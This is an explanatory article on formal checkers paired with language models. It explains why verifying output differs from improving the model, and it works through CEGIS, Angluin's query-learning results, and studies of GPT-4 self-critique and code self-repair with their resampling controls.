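# Why checking a language model's output does not by itself improve the model

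## What a checker decides, and what would have to change in the generator

A formal checker is a program that decides whether a piece of text, usually a computer program or a mathematical proof, meets an exactly stated condition. For decades people ran checkers on work they had written by hand, and more recently developers have connected them to large language models, which write programs and proofs quickly but often get them wrong. This works well because the checker rejects any output that fails the condition, so everything it accepts meets it. But the model itself may not improve. Given the same problem again, it can make the same mistake just as often, depending on what someone did with the checker's output.

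The model that is paired with a checker is the *generator*. Given a prompt, it defines a probability distribution over all possible outputs, and running it draws one output at random from that distribution. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey written for statisticians, gives the standard form for the probability of a text as p(s₁) · p(s₂ | s₁) · p(s₃ | s₁, s₂) and so on, where each s is a token (a word or part of one) and each factor depends on everything before it. The model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, fix those factors. So if the sampling settings stay the same, only a change to the prompt or the weights can alter how often the model writes something correct.

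The *checker* (many papers say "verifier") compares an output with a *specification*, the exact condition the output has to meet. An ordinary test suite is a checker whose specification is only that the program gives the right answer on particular inputs. Tan's MIT master's thesis, *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026), explains that testing samples a program's executions, whereas formal verification establishes a property for all of them. Formal verification dates back to the 1960s but stayed rare because writing the proofs takes so much labour. A proof is often three to ten times as long as the code, and people now use language models to write it.

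### One faulty program

Dafny is a programming language with a built-in verifier. The programmer writes code and annotations, Dafny turns both into logical conditions, and an automatic solver tries to prove them. The program below, adapted from an example in Tan's thesis, is meant to add up the whole numbers from 1 to n.

```
method Total(n: nat) returns (t: nat)
  ensures t == n * (n + 1) / 2
{
  t := 0;
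  var k := 0;
  while k < n
    invariant 0 <= k <= n
    invariant t == k * (k + 1) / 2
  {
    t := t + k;
    k := k + 1;
  }
}
```

The `ensures` line is the specification. The `invariant` lines state facts that should hold before and after every pass through the loop, and the solver needs them for its induction. The last two assignments in the loop body are in the wrong order. The program adds k before increasing it, so it sums 0 to n − 1 and its result is too small by n.

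A checker can return three things about this program, and they carry very different amounts of information. The *verdict* is the bare answer, here "fail". The *diagnostic* is whatever comes with the verdict, here a message that the solver could not prove that the loop preserves the second invariant. A *counterexample* is a concrete case where the program goes wrong, such as n = 1, for which it returns 0 instead of the specified 1.

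The diagnostic marks the proof step that failed, which is not necessarily the mistake. A programmer or model that assumes the marked invariant is wrong could change it to `t == k * (k - 1) / 2`, which the loop does preserve. The verifier would then report a failure at the `ensures` line instead, and the program would still contain the original mistake.

A checker is *sound* if it never accepts an output that violates the specification, and *complete* if it accepts every output that satisfies it. Verifiers like Dafny aim for soundness and give up completeness. With the two assignments in the right order and the second invariant deleted, the program computes every sum correctly, but Dafny rejects it because the solver no longer has any fact about t to reason from. *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025) reports that Dafny users often have to add annotations when the verifier does not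 succeed on its own. Such a rejection comes with no genuine counterexample, because none exists. Soundness also holds only relative to the specification, which can be weaker than what its author meant. If the `ensures` line had required only that t be non-negative, a program that always returned 0 would satisfy it.

"Sound" and "complete" do not have fixed meanings across the field. *Trusting the Verifier*, from the TPTP project, which collects test problems for theorem provers, defines them by the faults a verifier finds. It calls a verifier "complete" if it finds every fault, whereas people who verify programs would call that verifier "sound".

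### Where the verdict goes

The simplest way to use a checker's verdict is to filter, keeping the output if the checker accepts it and otherwise discarding it and asking again with the same prompt, which is *resampling*. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, an essay forecasting that AI will bring formal verification into the mainstream, argues that it does not matter if a model hallucinates nonsense, because the proof checker will reject an invalid proof and force a retry. This is right about the proof that is finally accepted, but each retry draws from the same distribution as the first attempt. Tan mentions a theorem prover, Goedel-Prover, that tried up to 25,600 candidates on its hardest problems. If the prompt and the weights stay fixed, the last candidate in such a run is as likely to be correct as the first. Only the accepted proof carries over to the next task, and it is useful only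 if that task needs it.

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a large current example of certified output, in which Anthropic and its partner Theorem used Claude to prove security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover any input under 64 MB at 239 entry points, on a modelled machine, and the kernel of the proof assistant Rocq checked them. The proofs would be equally valid whether Claude had needed one draft for each or a thousand.

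A second option is to add the checker's output to the prompt, for example by including the program and its error message and asking the model to try again. This is called *in-context feedback*. It changes the distribution the next draft comes from, because that distribution depends on both the prompt and the weights. The weights don't change, so the effect is gone when the next task starts with a fresh prompt, unless somebody copies the old message, or a lesson drawn from it, into the new prompt.

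The gains can still be large. On a pilot set of programming tasks in Lean, another proof assistant, Tan compared plain repair prompts with a more elaborate system that split each problem into subgoals and revised failed proofs. The pass rate rose from 46.2% to 69.2%. Both used the same base model, so the improvement came from the system around it. Elsewhere in the thesis, Tan notes that prompting and retrieval improve behaviour at the time of use but do not by themselves adapt the model's distribution to verification.

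The remaining option is to train. In *reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards* (RLVR), as Liu and colleagues define it, a checker rather than a human judge scores each output, often with a 1 or 0, and an optimiser then shifts the weights to make accepted outputs more probable and rejected ones less. This is the only option in which the checker's output becomes a *learning signal* that alters the model itself. The change persists in every later conversation with that copy of the model. It also affects problems the checker never scored, because the same weights serve all prompts. The model may do better, worse or about the same on those problems, and no checker certifies the results.

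The same checker verdicts can be used to filter a model's outputs and to train the model. Tan describes a system called SAFE, built for a verifier of Rust programs, that saves the outputs the checker accepted and uses them as training examples in later rounds. Without the training step, SAFE would only be a filter. Most people who run a checker on a commercial model's output can only filter, because they have no access to the weights.

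### Three success rates

Suppose a model writes a correct proof 20% of the time, on every problem and independently on every try. This is its *first-try success rate*, the probability that a single output, written without feedback, is correct. Now suppose the model gets ten tries, and a checker accepts every correct proof and rejects every incorrect one. All ten tries fail with probability 0.8¹⁰, about 11%, so the system delivers a certified proof with probability of about 89%. This second probability is *success within k attempts*, here with k = 10.

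An eleventh try would still have a 20% chance of success, and so would the first try at a new problem. The 89% success rate is for the model and the checker together, and reaching it takes up to ten drafts per problem. The checker still matters because without it the user couldn't tell which of the ten drafts were correct, and on average only two would be.

The figure depends on generous assumptions, including that the checker accepts every correct proof and that all problems are equally hard. If the checker is incomplete and accepts only half of the correct proofs, chosen at random, each try yields an accepted proof 10% of the time and ten tries get to about 65%. The model then needs more attempts, but the accepted proofs are as trustworthy as before. Uneven difficulty lowers the success rate further. If a model is right 40% of the time on half of the problems and never on the other half,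 its first-try rate still averages 20%, but ten tries solve just under 50% of the problems, and more tries can't raise the rate above 50%.

The third quantity is *success on a revision*, which is how often the next draft is correct after a draft has failed and the model has seen the feedback. It is the easiest of the three to misread, because a fresh draft written without feedback would sometimes have been correct too. If the model that is right 20% of the time on every problem has a revision rate of 20%, the feedback contributed nothing. The uneven model's failures come disproportionately from the problems it can never do, so after a failure, a second try without feedback succeeds only 15% of the time. Its revisions therefore have to succeed more than 15% of the time to show that feedback helped.

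A model could also fix every failed draft after seeing the error message and still get 80% of its first drafts wrong indefinitely.

### The verifier's law

*Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (Jason Wei, 2025) offers a reasonable argument for worrying less about the gap between checking and learning. Wei observes that some tasks, such as Sudoku, are far easier to check than to do. He argues that being able to verify solutions is equivalent to being able to create an environment for reinforcement learning. His "verifier's law" therefore holds that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is, and that AI will solve every task that is both possible to solve and easy to verify.

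Wei defines a verifiable task as one where people agree on what a good solution is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the result tracks quality closely, and many solutions to a single problem are easy to rank. When those conditions hold, training can take many steps with a lot of signal in each. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, argued similarly, in a passage Willison (2025) reproduced on his blog, that a neural network can in effect practise a task if the task can be restarted and attempted many times, with each attempt scored automatically.

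This is plausible as a claim about where training will go well. Wei's evidence is that nearly all popular benchmarks of the past ten years meet his first four conditions, and that AI has solved most of the benchmarks anyone has proposed. But a benchmark score measures the whole system, not only the trained model. Tan credits recent theorem-proving results, including nearly 88% on PutnamBench, a set of hard university-level problems, to training on the checker's verdicts and to more search when the system is used. The score alone does not show how much each contributed.

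The law also assumes several steps, the most obvious being that somebody trains the model. Being able to build a training environment doesn't mean that anyone has run one, and checking the output of a model with frozen weights doesn't train it.

The generator also has to succeed now and then. Wei stipulates that the task be "possible to solve", but reinforcement learning needs the model being trained to be able to solve it at its present level, within the number of attempts that training allows. A model that is right once in a thousand tries and gets sixteen tries at a problem will produce no accepted output about 98% of the time, and sixteen scores of zero do not favour any draft over another. Liu and colleagues name such rare positive signals as a main statistical difficulty of the method. Wei concedes that most benchmarks only mark answers right or wrong, and suggests averaging over many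 examples to get a graded score. That average can rank two models, but not two failed proofs of the same theorem, which is the comparison a model that never succeeds would need.

Last, the gain has to carry over to problems outside the training set, and Wei's favourite example suggests that it may not. AlphaEvolve, a Google system, looks for record-breaking solutions to problems such as fitting eleven hexagons into the smallest possible larger one. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes how it works. A language model alters the better programs in a stored population, an evaluator scores the results, and the population improves round by round. The loop is built to improve the stored programs. Wei calls this overfitting to a single problem, and adds that nobody minds when the problem is valuable and unsolved. But it matters to someone who wants correct Dafny for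 a method that no one has written yet.

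## Counterexample-guided synthesis with a symbolic solver and with a language model

Computer scientists connected checkers to automatic program writers well before language models could write code. In the best-known of these methods, *counterexample-guided inductive synthesis* (CEGIS), each failed draft narrows the choices for the next, which is easy to prove. *Program sketching* (Solar-Lezama, 2012) describes the version behind the programming language Sketch. The programmer writes most of a program, leaves holes where the details are fiddly, and supplies a specification, which can be a slow but obviously correct version of the same program. The system must fill the holes so that the program meets the specification on every input.

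To do this it keeps a list of test inputs, which starts with a single random one, and repeats three steps.

1. A solver looks for values for the holes that make the program correct on every input in the list. If no such values exist, the sketch has no solution and the loop stops.
2. A checker looks for any input, within a set bound, on which this candidate fails. If there is none, the candidate is the answer.
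3. If the checker finds a failing input, that counterexample joins the list and the loop returns to step 1.

The solver in step 1 is a SAT solver, a program that either finds values satisfying a set of logical constraints or shows that none exist. It only has to handle the inputs on the short list, not all possible inputs.

### A run with sixteen candidates

Suppose the program is ax + b, where the holes a and b can each be 0, 1, 2 or 3, giving sixteen candidate pairs. The specification is that the output equals 2x + 1 for every whole number x from 0 to 7. To keep the run short, the list starts empty, the solver tries small values first, and the checker reports the smallest x that fails.

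| Proposal (a, b) | Checker's reply | What the list now requires | Pairs left |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | fails at x = 0, where the output should be 1 | b = 1 | 4 |
| (0, 1) | fails at x = 1, where the output should be 3 | b = 1 and a = 2 | 1 |
| (2, 1) | correct for all eight values of x | | |

The solver can never propose a rejected pair again, because it only proposes pairs that are correct on every counterexample in the list, and the list never shrinks. Each failure therefore removes at least one candidate, so with a finite number of candidates the loop must either reach a correct one or run out. Here it could take at most sixteen proposals. It took three because a counterexample also removes every other candidate that gets the same input wrong. The failure at x = 0 eliminated twelve pairs, eleven of which the solver had never proposed. A generator that drew pairs at random without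 excluding rejected ones would need sixteen proposals on average, and could need many more.

This depends on a counterexample meaning the same thing for every candidate, and it doesn't always. In a multithreaded program, a failure is a particular order of events, and another candidate may not have the same events. Solar-Lezama, in *The Sketching Approach to Program Synthesis*, explains that the system then has to work out which part of the ordering caused the error, so that it can also rule out other candidates with the same fault.

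The termination argument gives no useful limit on the running time. Solar-Lezama admits that the method's theoretical convergence properties "are not great", since a sketch can easily have more than 2³⁰⁰ candidates. He relies instead on the empirical hypothesis that, for most sketches, a handful of inputs covers all the corner cases, so any candidate that is correct on those inputs is correct on all of them. The hypothesis held up well for the AES encryption cipher, where the system found more than a thousand 32-bit constants after analysing only 600 candidates.

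The synthesis loop had to go through all 256 possible inputs for a program that adds two 4-bit numbers by looking up the answer in a table whose entries are all holes, because each counterexample reveals only one entry. If the values that fill the holes have no upper bound, the loop may never stop. In one of Solar-Lezama's examples, the solver must find a whole number whose binary digits alternate forever. No such number exists, but for any finite list of digits the solver can always find a number that fits.

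The solver doesn't get better at solving sketches. Solar-Lezama used Sketch to find the lowest 0 in a 32-bit word with the expression `~(x + ??) & (x + ??)`, where each `??` is a hole. Sketch found the constants 0 and 1 in under a second. He then asked whether the same expression could find the lowest 1, and Sketch found a different pair of constants that works, also in under a second. The second run started again from the full set of constants because the counterexamples from the first run describe a different specification. Similarly, if the target in the small example changes from 2x + 1 to 3x + 2, the solver's first proposal is (0, 0) again. Even if the target stayed 2x + 1, a new run would start with (0, 0) unless somebody had saved the counterexamples.

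### How many counterexamples a learner needs

Dana Angluin, a computer scientist at Yale, worked out much of the theory of learning from counterexamples in the 1980s. In her setting, a learner tries to identify an unknown set, such as a set of strings. It can make an *equivalence query*, in which it proposes a set and gets back either "yes" or a counterexample, an element that belongs to only one of the two sets. The query never misses a mistake and never reports a false one. But the learner can't choose which counterexample it gets, so its method has to work even with the least helpful ones.

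*Queries and Concept Learning* (Angluin, 1988) gives an example that amounts to guessing a password. The unknown set contains exactly one string of n bits, and the learner may only propose sets of that kind. If it wrongly proposes the set containing 0110, the counterexample can be 0110 itself, which is in the proposed set but not in the target. This rules out only that proposal. In the worst case the learner needs 2ⁿ − 1 queries, which is over a million for 20 bits. The termination argument for CEGIS applies to this learner, but it guarantees only that the search ends within this exponential number of queries.

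The difficulty disappears if the learner may also propose the empty set, because the only possible counterexample is then the secret string. More generally, a learner that may propose any set can take a majority vote. It proposes the set of elements that more than half of the remaining candidates include, so any counterexample rules out at least half of the candidates. This takes about log₂ N queries for N candidates, or 20 instead of a million. But the learner has to keep track of every remaining candidate, which Angluin calls infeasible for most domains.

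Much of this theory is about regular languages, the sets of strings that a finite automaton can recognise. A finite automaton is a machine that reads a string one symbol at a time, moves between a fixed number of states, and accepts or rejects the string depending on the state it ends in. In 1987 Angluin published L*, an algorithm that learns any regular language efficiently. But L* needs a second kind of question, the *membership query*, in which the learner asks whether a particular string belongs to the target.

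L* keeps a table of beginnings and endings of strings, and uses membership queries to find out which combinations belong to the language. If adding the same ending to two beginnings gives one string in the language and one outside it, the two beginnings must lead to different states. Once the table describes a complete automaton, L* submits it as an equivalence query, and any counterexample reveals at least one missing state. An automaton with m states therefore takes at most m equivalence queries, as Worrell (2017) explains in the lecture notes *Exactly Learning Regular Languages with Membership and Equivalence Queries*.

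Angluin (1990) proved in *Negative Results for Equivalence Queries* that without membership queries, no algorithm can identify every finite automaton from equivalence queries in polynomial time, meaning time bounded by a fixed power of the problem's size. The proof generalises the password example. Angluin constructs a large family of targets such that, for every reasonably small automaton, there is a string that it classifies differently from nearly all of the targets. An adversary who answers each proposed automaton with its string always gives a true counterexample but eliminates only a tiny fraction of the family.

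Angluin calls this property "approximate fingerprints", and the result doesn't depend on unproven assumptions about computational complexity. Gavaldà proved the converse in *On the Power of Equivalence Queries* (1994), showing that any class without the property has a learning strategy that needs only polynomially many equivalence queries.

A checker usually returns the first failing input its search reaches, not one chosen to help or hinder the synthesizer. Small counterexamples help people locate bugs, so developers of verification tools have put a lot of work into producing them. Jha and Seshia (2014), in *Are There Good Mistakes?*, studied whether small counterexamples also help CEGIS when the set of candidates is infinite and the loop might never finish. They proved that always supplying the smallest counterexample does not change which classes of programs the loop can eventually learn.

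That result concerns whether the loop finds a solution at all, not how quickly. In the example with sixteen pairs, the smallest counterexample was a poor choice. If the checker had returned x = 7 instead of x = 0 for the first proposal, the requirement 7a + b = 15 would have left only (2, 1), and the second proposal would have been correct.

Jha and Seshia (2015) proved in *A Theory of Formal Synthesis via Inductive Learning* that the loop can learn strictly less if the checker never reports a counterexample above some fixed size. Suppose the limit is 100 and the target program accepts every number above 200. A candidate that accepts every number above 150 is wrong only on the numbers from 151 to 200. These all exceed the limit, so the checker cannot report any of them.

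They also considered checkers that only report counterexamples smaller than some correct example already seen. Engineers do something similar when they simulate a system only for as long as its known good runs last. If the learner can remember everything, this limit also has only disadvantages, because a learner with an unrestricted checker can imitate one with a limited checker by removing just the counterexamples that are too big from its proposal and asking again after each one.

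If the learner's memory is finite, however, the limited checker lets it learn some classes that it could not learn before, but prevents it from learning others that it could. Jha and Seshia call this counterintuitive. A plausible explanation is that the checker's replies now depend on earlier examples that the learner no longer stores, so the replies give it some information about those examples.

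The loop always finishes when the set of candidates is finite, so the remaining question is how long it takes. Jha and Seshia show that solving such a problem with the fewest queries is NP-hard, so nobody expects a fast general method. Each example rules out some wrong candidates, and finding the smallest set of examples that rules out all of them is a known hard problem called set cover.

They also give a lower bound, the *teaching dimension*, which is the number of examples a helpful teacher would need to single out the hardest target. This bound can be far below the number the loop needs. For the password it is 1, because the teacher can show the string, but a learner with an unhelpful checker still needs 2ⁿ − 1 queries.

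### A language model in the solver's place

A language model can take over step 1 of the loop. In *Counterexample Guided Learning in the Large using Reasoning Agents*, Liu, Sala and colleagues (2026) tried this with regular expressions, which are patterns that describe regular languages. In one of their notations, (a b + a c)* matches any sequence of zero or more blocks, each either "ab" or "ac". The model sees strings labeled by whether a hidden pattern matches them, and has to write a pattern that matches exactly the strings the hidden pattern does.

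They chose this task because the checker is exact. Standard software turns the two patterns into automata, decides whether they are equivalent and, if they aren't, produces strings that only one of them matches. They wanted to measure how well a model uses feedback, not to find a better way of learning regular languages. The largest target automaton had nine states, so L* would have needed at most nine equivalence queries per target, plus membership queries.

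The main model was gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with public weights. It started with up to eight labelled strings and had up to twelve rounds, each adding up to 250 counterexamples to the prompt. Its weights never changed, and every new target began with a fresh prompt.

The termination argument doesn't apply to this setup because it requires every proposal to be correct on all the stored counterexamples, which a SAT solver guarantees and a language model does not. Liu, Sala and colleagues found that models sometimes ignored instructions or returned patterns that were invalid or contradicted examples in the prompt. A model that contradicts its examples can propose the same wrong pattern twice, even when the string that refutes it is in the prompt.

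So the researchers added an inner loop called *repair*. An ordinary program tests whether the new pattern is valid and whether it labels every stored example correctly. If not, the model gets the list of failures and tries again, up to three tries in all. This restores consistency only some of the time. If all three tries fail, the loop passes on the pattern with the best score, which is based half on validity and half on the share of examples labeled correctly. The full system also includes *reflection*, in which the model writes a short explanation of each pattern and later sees it alongside the new counterexamples.

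They also changed the form of the counterexamples. A list of individual strings can be repetitive, because one mistake may affect S2#run, S3#run, S4#run and so on. The checker can detect that all the digits behave alike at that point in the automaton, so it reports S[0-9]#run once. This *clustered counterexample* carries more information than a single string, because the same label applies to every string of that form.

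In the comparison runs, the model got randomly chosen labelled strings instead of counterexamples, starting with three and growing to as many as 3,000 before the run counted as a failure. The researchers sorted the targets by how deeply their repetition operators nest, which predicted difficulty better than the number of states did. Every method solved all the targets that had no repetition.

On the hardest group of simple patterns, nested four deep, 2 of 63 runs succeeded with random strings (3.2%) and 24 of 63 with the full system (38.1%). On the hardest group from a second set, whose notation is richer and closer to everyday use, the success rate rose from 38.9% to 74.1%. Most of the improvement came from the clustered counterexamples, which raised the two success rates to 23.8% and 68.5% without repair or reflection.

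To measure each part's contribution, the researchers removed the parts one at a time and tested on the easier simple patterns. Each figure below is the percentage of 21 patterns solved, with one run per pattern, so a single pattern changes a figure by almost five percentage points.

| Version of the system | Nesting depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 100.0% | 85.7% | 76.2% |
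| No instruction to prefer simple patterns | 100.0% | 85.7% | 71.4% |
| No reflection | 95.2% | 76.2% | 76.2% |
| No repair | 85.7% | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| Individual strings instead of clusters | 90.5% | 47.6% | 52.4% |
| Clusters only, no repair or reflection | 85.7% | 71.4% | 61.9% |
| Random strings | 52.4% | 14.3% | 19.0% |

At depths 2 and 3, replacing the clusters with individual strings hurts performance more than any other single change. This is also the cleanest comparison in the study, because both versions allow the same number of rounds and repairs and differ only in what the counterexamples contain. The model must therefore be using the content of the feedback, and the form of that content matters a great deal.

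The figures for repair are harder to interpret. The equivalence checker also tests every retry in the repair loop, and the run counts as a success if the pattern passes, so the model can submit up to 36 patterns for a target with repair, compared with 12 without it. Some of the benefit may come from restoring consistency and some from having more attempts. Liu, Sala and colleagues say that a larger gain from repair is expected because it uses more computation.

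They did test one version in which the model wrote ten patterns at once each round and the system kept the one with the best repair score. It did no better than a single pattern per round with clusters alone. This counts against the idea that more candidates are enough, although the pattern with the best repair score is the one that best fits the stored examples, which isn't necessarily the correct one.

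Reflection looks even weaker. Removing it raised the success rate at the hardest level of the richer patterns from 77.8% to 88.9%, but that is a difference of about two patterns and could easily be noise.

Some of the failures came from writing the answer incorrectly rather than from failing to infer the pattern. Counterexamples helped little when the prompt didn't explain how to write the answer. In a separate test with a bare prompt and individual counterexamples, gpt-oss-120b solved 14.3% of the patterns at depth 1 and none at depth 2. When the prompt specified the required notation and answer format, it solved 71.4% and 33.3%.

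The choice of model mattered as much as the loop. The full system solved more patterns than random strings alone for all four model configurations the researchers tried. But with random strings alone, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning setting solved 75.0% of the depth-3 patterns, almost the same share as gpt-oss-120b solved with the full system. At depth 4, the full system solved 85.7% of patterns with GPT-5.4, compared with 38.1% with gpt-oss-120b.

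The study has no version in which the model is told only that its pattern is wrong and then tries again as often as the full system does. That comparison would help explain the headline gains. It would also need different sampling settings, because the researchers ran the models at a temperature of zero. At that setting a model always chooses its most probable next token, so asking again with the same prompt would mostly produce the same pattern.

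## GPT-4 with a correct checker: how much of the gain is retrying

A feedback loop gives a model extra attempts as well as feedback, and the extra attempts alone would raise its score. Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2025) separated the two effects in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*. They tested the June 2023 version of GPT-4 on four kinds of puzzle that ordinary programs can check exactly, then removed the feedback and kept only the checker and the retries. Most of the gain remained on three of the four kinds of puzzle.

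In the Game of 24, the model has to combine four given numbers into an arithmetic expression that equals 24. In graph colouring, it has to colour the points of a network so that no two connected points match. In Blocksworld, it has to give a sequence of actions that rearranges stacks of blocks. Mystery Blocksworld is the same problem with misleading names. For example, the action "succumb" is only possible if a condition called "pain" is true. The checker for both Blocksworld versions was VAL, a program that goes through a plan action by action and tests whether each one is possible and whether the plan reaches the goal.

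GPT-4 got 100 instances of each puzzle and up to 15 rounds per instance. In the feedback conditions, the prompt contained every earlier attempt and the feedback on it. *Binary* feedback gave only whether the answer was correct, *first-error* feedback described the first mistake, and *all-errors* feedback described every mistake. In the self-critique condition, GPT-4 judged its own answers and wrote the criticism. In the resampling condition, the checker tested the answers, but GPT-4 received no feedback. The figures are percentages of puzzles solved.

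| Puzzle | Single prompt | Self-critique | Binary | First error | All errors | 15 resamples | 25 resamples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5 | 3 | 36 | 38 | – | 28 | 42 |
| Graph colouring | 16 | 2 | 38 | 37 | 34 | 40 | 44 |
| Blocksworld | 40 | 55 | 60 | 87 | 83 | 68 | 72 |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4 | 0 | 10 | 8 | 6 | 9 | 14 |

### The resampling control

Going from a single prompt to a feedback loop gives the model more attempts, adds a checker that picks out any correct one, and puts criticism in the prompt. Resampling keeps the attempts and the checker but drops the criticism. If it scores as well as the loop, the criticism didn't cause the gain.

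By this test, feedback gave no improvement on graph colouring or Mystery Blocksworld. In the Game of 24, feedback beat resampling by eight to ten percentage points at 15 attempts, but with only 100 puzzles that difference could be chance. Resampling 25 times did better than either method did with 15 attempts. Resampling also costs less per attempt, because its prompt stays short while a feedback conversation grows with every attempt. When Stechly and colleagues allowed 150 resamples, GPT-4 solved 70% of the puzzles. Tree of Thoughts, a more elaborate search method, had a reported score of 74% at a similar cost.

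Retrying helped only because of the checker. Without it, taking the most common of 15 answers scored 6%, 14%, 42% and 4% on the four puzzles, almost the same as a single prompt.

Retrying also had limits. GPT-4 solved 40% of the graphs within 15 attempts. If each attempt had had a 16% chance of success on every graph, it would have solved about 93%, so it must have had almost no chance on many of them. Useful feedback would have helped most on those graphs, but the feedback GPT-4 received didn't help there.

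One published transcript shows how feedback can go wrong. The numbers were 1, 1, 4 and 6, for which 1 × 1 × 4 × 6 is a solution. GPT-4's third attempt gave a correct expression, (6 / (1 / 4)) * 1, after a sentence of explanation. The checker rejected the expression as malformed. GPT-4 then removed both the explanation and the final "* 1", so its next attempt used only three of the four numbers. Stechly and colleagues write that the sound verifier accepts every correct answer, but here it rejected one because of its format, and its message didn't identify the problem.

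### The exception

Blocksworld doesn't fit the conclusion. GPT-4 solved 87% of the puzzles with first-error feedback, against 68% with 15 resamples and 72% with 25, and a gap this large is unlikely to be chance. Stechly and colleagues say that the three levels of feedback show "very little difference". That is true for the other types of puzzle, but in Blocksworld first-error feedback scored 27 percentage points higher than binary feedback, where the model learns only that its answer was wrong. The failed attempts in the prompt can't explain the gain either, because binary feedback included them too and scored 60%, below resampling.

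A plausible reason why plans would benefit more than sums is that the checker's feedback on a plan identifies what to fix. For example, a report that the fifth action is impossible because another block is in the way also shows that the first four actions are possible. Feedback that an expression equals 15 is much less helpful for finding one that equals 24.

But Mystery Blocksworld has the same logical structure, and its checker reports the same kinds of mistake. GPT-4 solved 8% of those puzzles with first-error feedback and 9% with resampling. So the information in a message is not enough to predict whether it will help. GPT-4 could use a precise description of its mistake when the puzzle was about blocks, but apparently not when the same puzzle used unfamiliar words.

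### When GPT-4 checked itself

A checker that accepts every correct answer can't push the score below that of a single prompt, because a correct first attempt ends the loop. But in a separate test of its judgement, GPT-4 rejected 113 of 118 correct colourings (96%) and 100 of 103 correct Mystery Blocksworld plans (97%). Its graph colouring score fell from 16% to 2% because it discarded almost every correct answer it had and wrote another, usually a worse one, until the rounds ran out.

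GPT-4's overall accuracy as a judge hides how often it rejected correct plans. It judged 80% of the Mystery Blocksworld plans correctly, but 397 of the 500 plans were wrong and it called nearly all 500 wrong. In ordinary Blocksworld it rejected only 15% of correct plans, and self-critique raised the score from 40% to 55%. With self-critique, GPT-4 solved only two fewer puzzles in the Game of 24 and four fewer in Mystery Blocksworld, so the evidence that self-critique does harm comes mainly from graph colouring.

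The written criticism was also unreliable. In graph colouring, GPT-4 typically wrote that two points with the same colour were connected when they weren't. Feedback like this can steer the next attempt away from a correct answer.

Better checking largely fixed the self-critique loop on Game of 24. When the researchers asked GPT-4 to reason step by step before judging an expression, its false rejection rate fell from 21% to 4%, and the loop solved 32% of puzzles instead of 3%. That is close to the 38% solved with the external checker, but the judging used 17 times as many output tokens. The same change didn't work for graph colouring, where GPT-4 still rejected 60% of correct answers and the loop solved no problems.

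A model can also accept too many of its own wrong answers. In *Sample More, Reflect Less*, Mirzaei (2026) tested Reflexion, in which the model retries only if it judges its own answer to be wrong. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, judged its answer correct on every maths question and so never retried. Mirzaei also compared several such methods with repeated sampling and a majority vote, using the same number of tokens and no external checker. In all 18 comparisons where a model inspected its own work, the method did worse than sampling, though some of the differences were not statistically reliable. The largest model tested had only 7 billion parameters.

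### Repairing a program or writing another

Olausson, Inala and colleagues had earlier studied the same question for code in *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?* (2023). They had models write Python programs and ran the programs against tests. If a program failed, the model was given the program and the error message, explained the mistake, and wrote a repaired version. The researchers compared this with having the models write the same total number of programs from scratch.

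The result depended on how the budget was divided between first drafts and repairs. With GPT-4 on APPS, a set of programming challenges, ten first drafts with one repair each gave a pass rate 1.05 times that of 20 fresh programs. Two first drafts with ten repairs each gave only 0.97 times the pass rate of 22 fresh programs. The best division for GPT-4 was about 8% better than fresh sampling. Several different drafts raise the chance that one is close to correct, while ten repairs of a hopeless draft may all fail. Problems whose programs are easy to repair also tend to be easy to solve afresh, which makes it hard to predict which strategy will do better.

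This gain from repair is modest, perhaps because the models explained their mistakes badly. To test this, Olausson and colleagues had 16 people explain the faults in 40 programs that GPT-4 had written. GPT-4 then repaired the programs using either a person's explanation or its own. The repairs passed 52.6% of the time with human explanations and 33.3% with GPT-4's. GPT-4's explanations were obviously inaccurate in 32 of 80 cases, compared with 7 of 80 for the human ones.

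The model, the faulty programs and the number of repairs per explanation were the same here, so the difference must come from the explanations. This shows that the content of feedback can matter. But a person who understands the task can suggest a different algorithm, while a test suite can only identify an input on which the program fails. The human result is evidence that GPT-4 could use a good diagnosis, but it doesn't show that GPT-4 could get one from an error message.

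### The control on newer models

Some recent studies still report gains from feedback without controlling for retries. In *Assessing LLM Program Reasoning through Equivalence Proofs* (2026), models had to prove claims about programs, and the share of correct proofs rose from 56.4% to 79.7% with verifier feedback. For Anthropic's Opus, it rose from 54.5% to 97.5%. The lower figures score a single response and the higher ones score the final proof after revisions, so the gains include whatever a second or third independent attempt would have achieved.

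Verma (2026), in *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, ran the control with an added placebo. After a failed program, the model retried under one of three conditions: with nothing new, with the failed program and a notice that it was incorrect, or with the failed program and the actual test output. The second condition is the placebo, because it has the form of feedback without any diagnosis. The models were small Qwen2.5 coding models, with up to eight retries on 378 short Python tasks. The table gives the percentage solved.

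| Model size | No retries | Fresh attempts | Failed program and notice | Failed program and test output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 56.6 | 74.9 | 68.8 | 68.8 |
| 3 billion | 59.8 | 77.8 | 70.9 | 73.5 |
| 7 billion | 70.9 | 82.0 | 80.2 | 81.0 |

With test feedback, the smallest model scores 12 points higher than with no retries but 6 points lower than with fresh attempts. Verma attributes the 6-point loss to anchoring, meaning that a model shown its failed program tends to write nearly the same program again. This happened in 33–68% of retries that included the old program and in 2–14% of fresh ones. The loss was smaller for models whose first attempts were better, presumably because staying close to a better draft does less harm.

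The placebo also exposes a weakness in the plain resampling control, which measures only a net effect. If a useful message and a harmful old draft cancelled out, the loop would tie with resampling even though the model had used the message. Verma found no measurable benefit from the test output once the old program was in the prompt. But *Falsification, Not Exposure* (2026), a similar study of three small code models, found that facts from running the program undid some of the harm. Whether such feedback helps is therefore unsettled even for small models.

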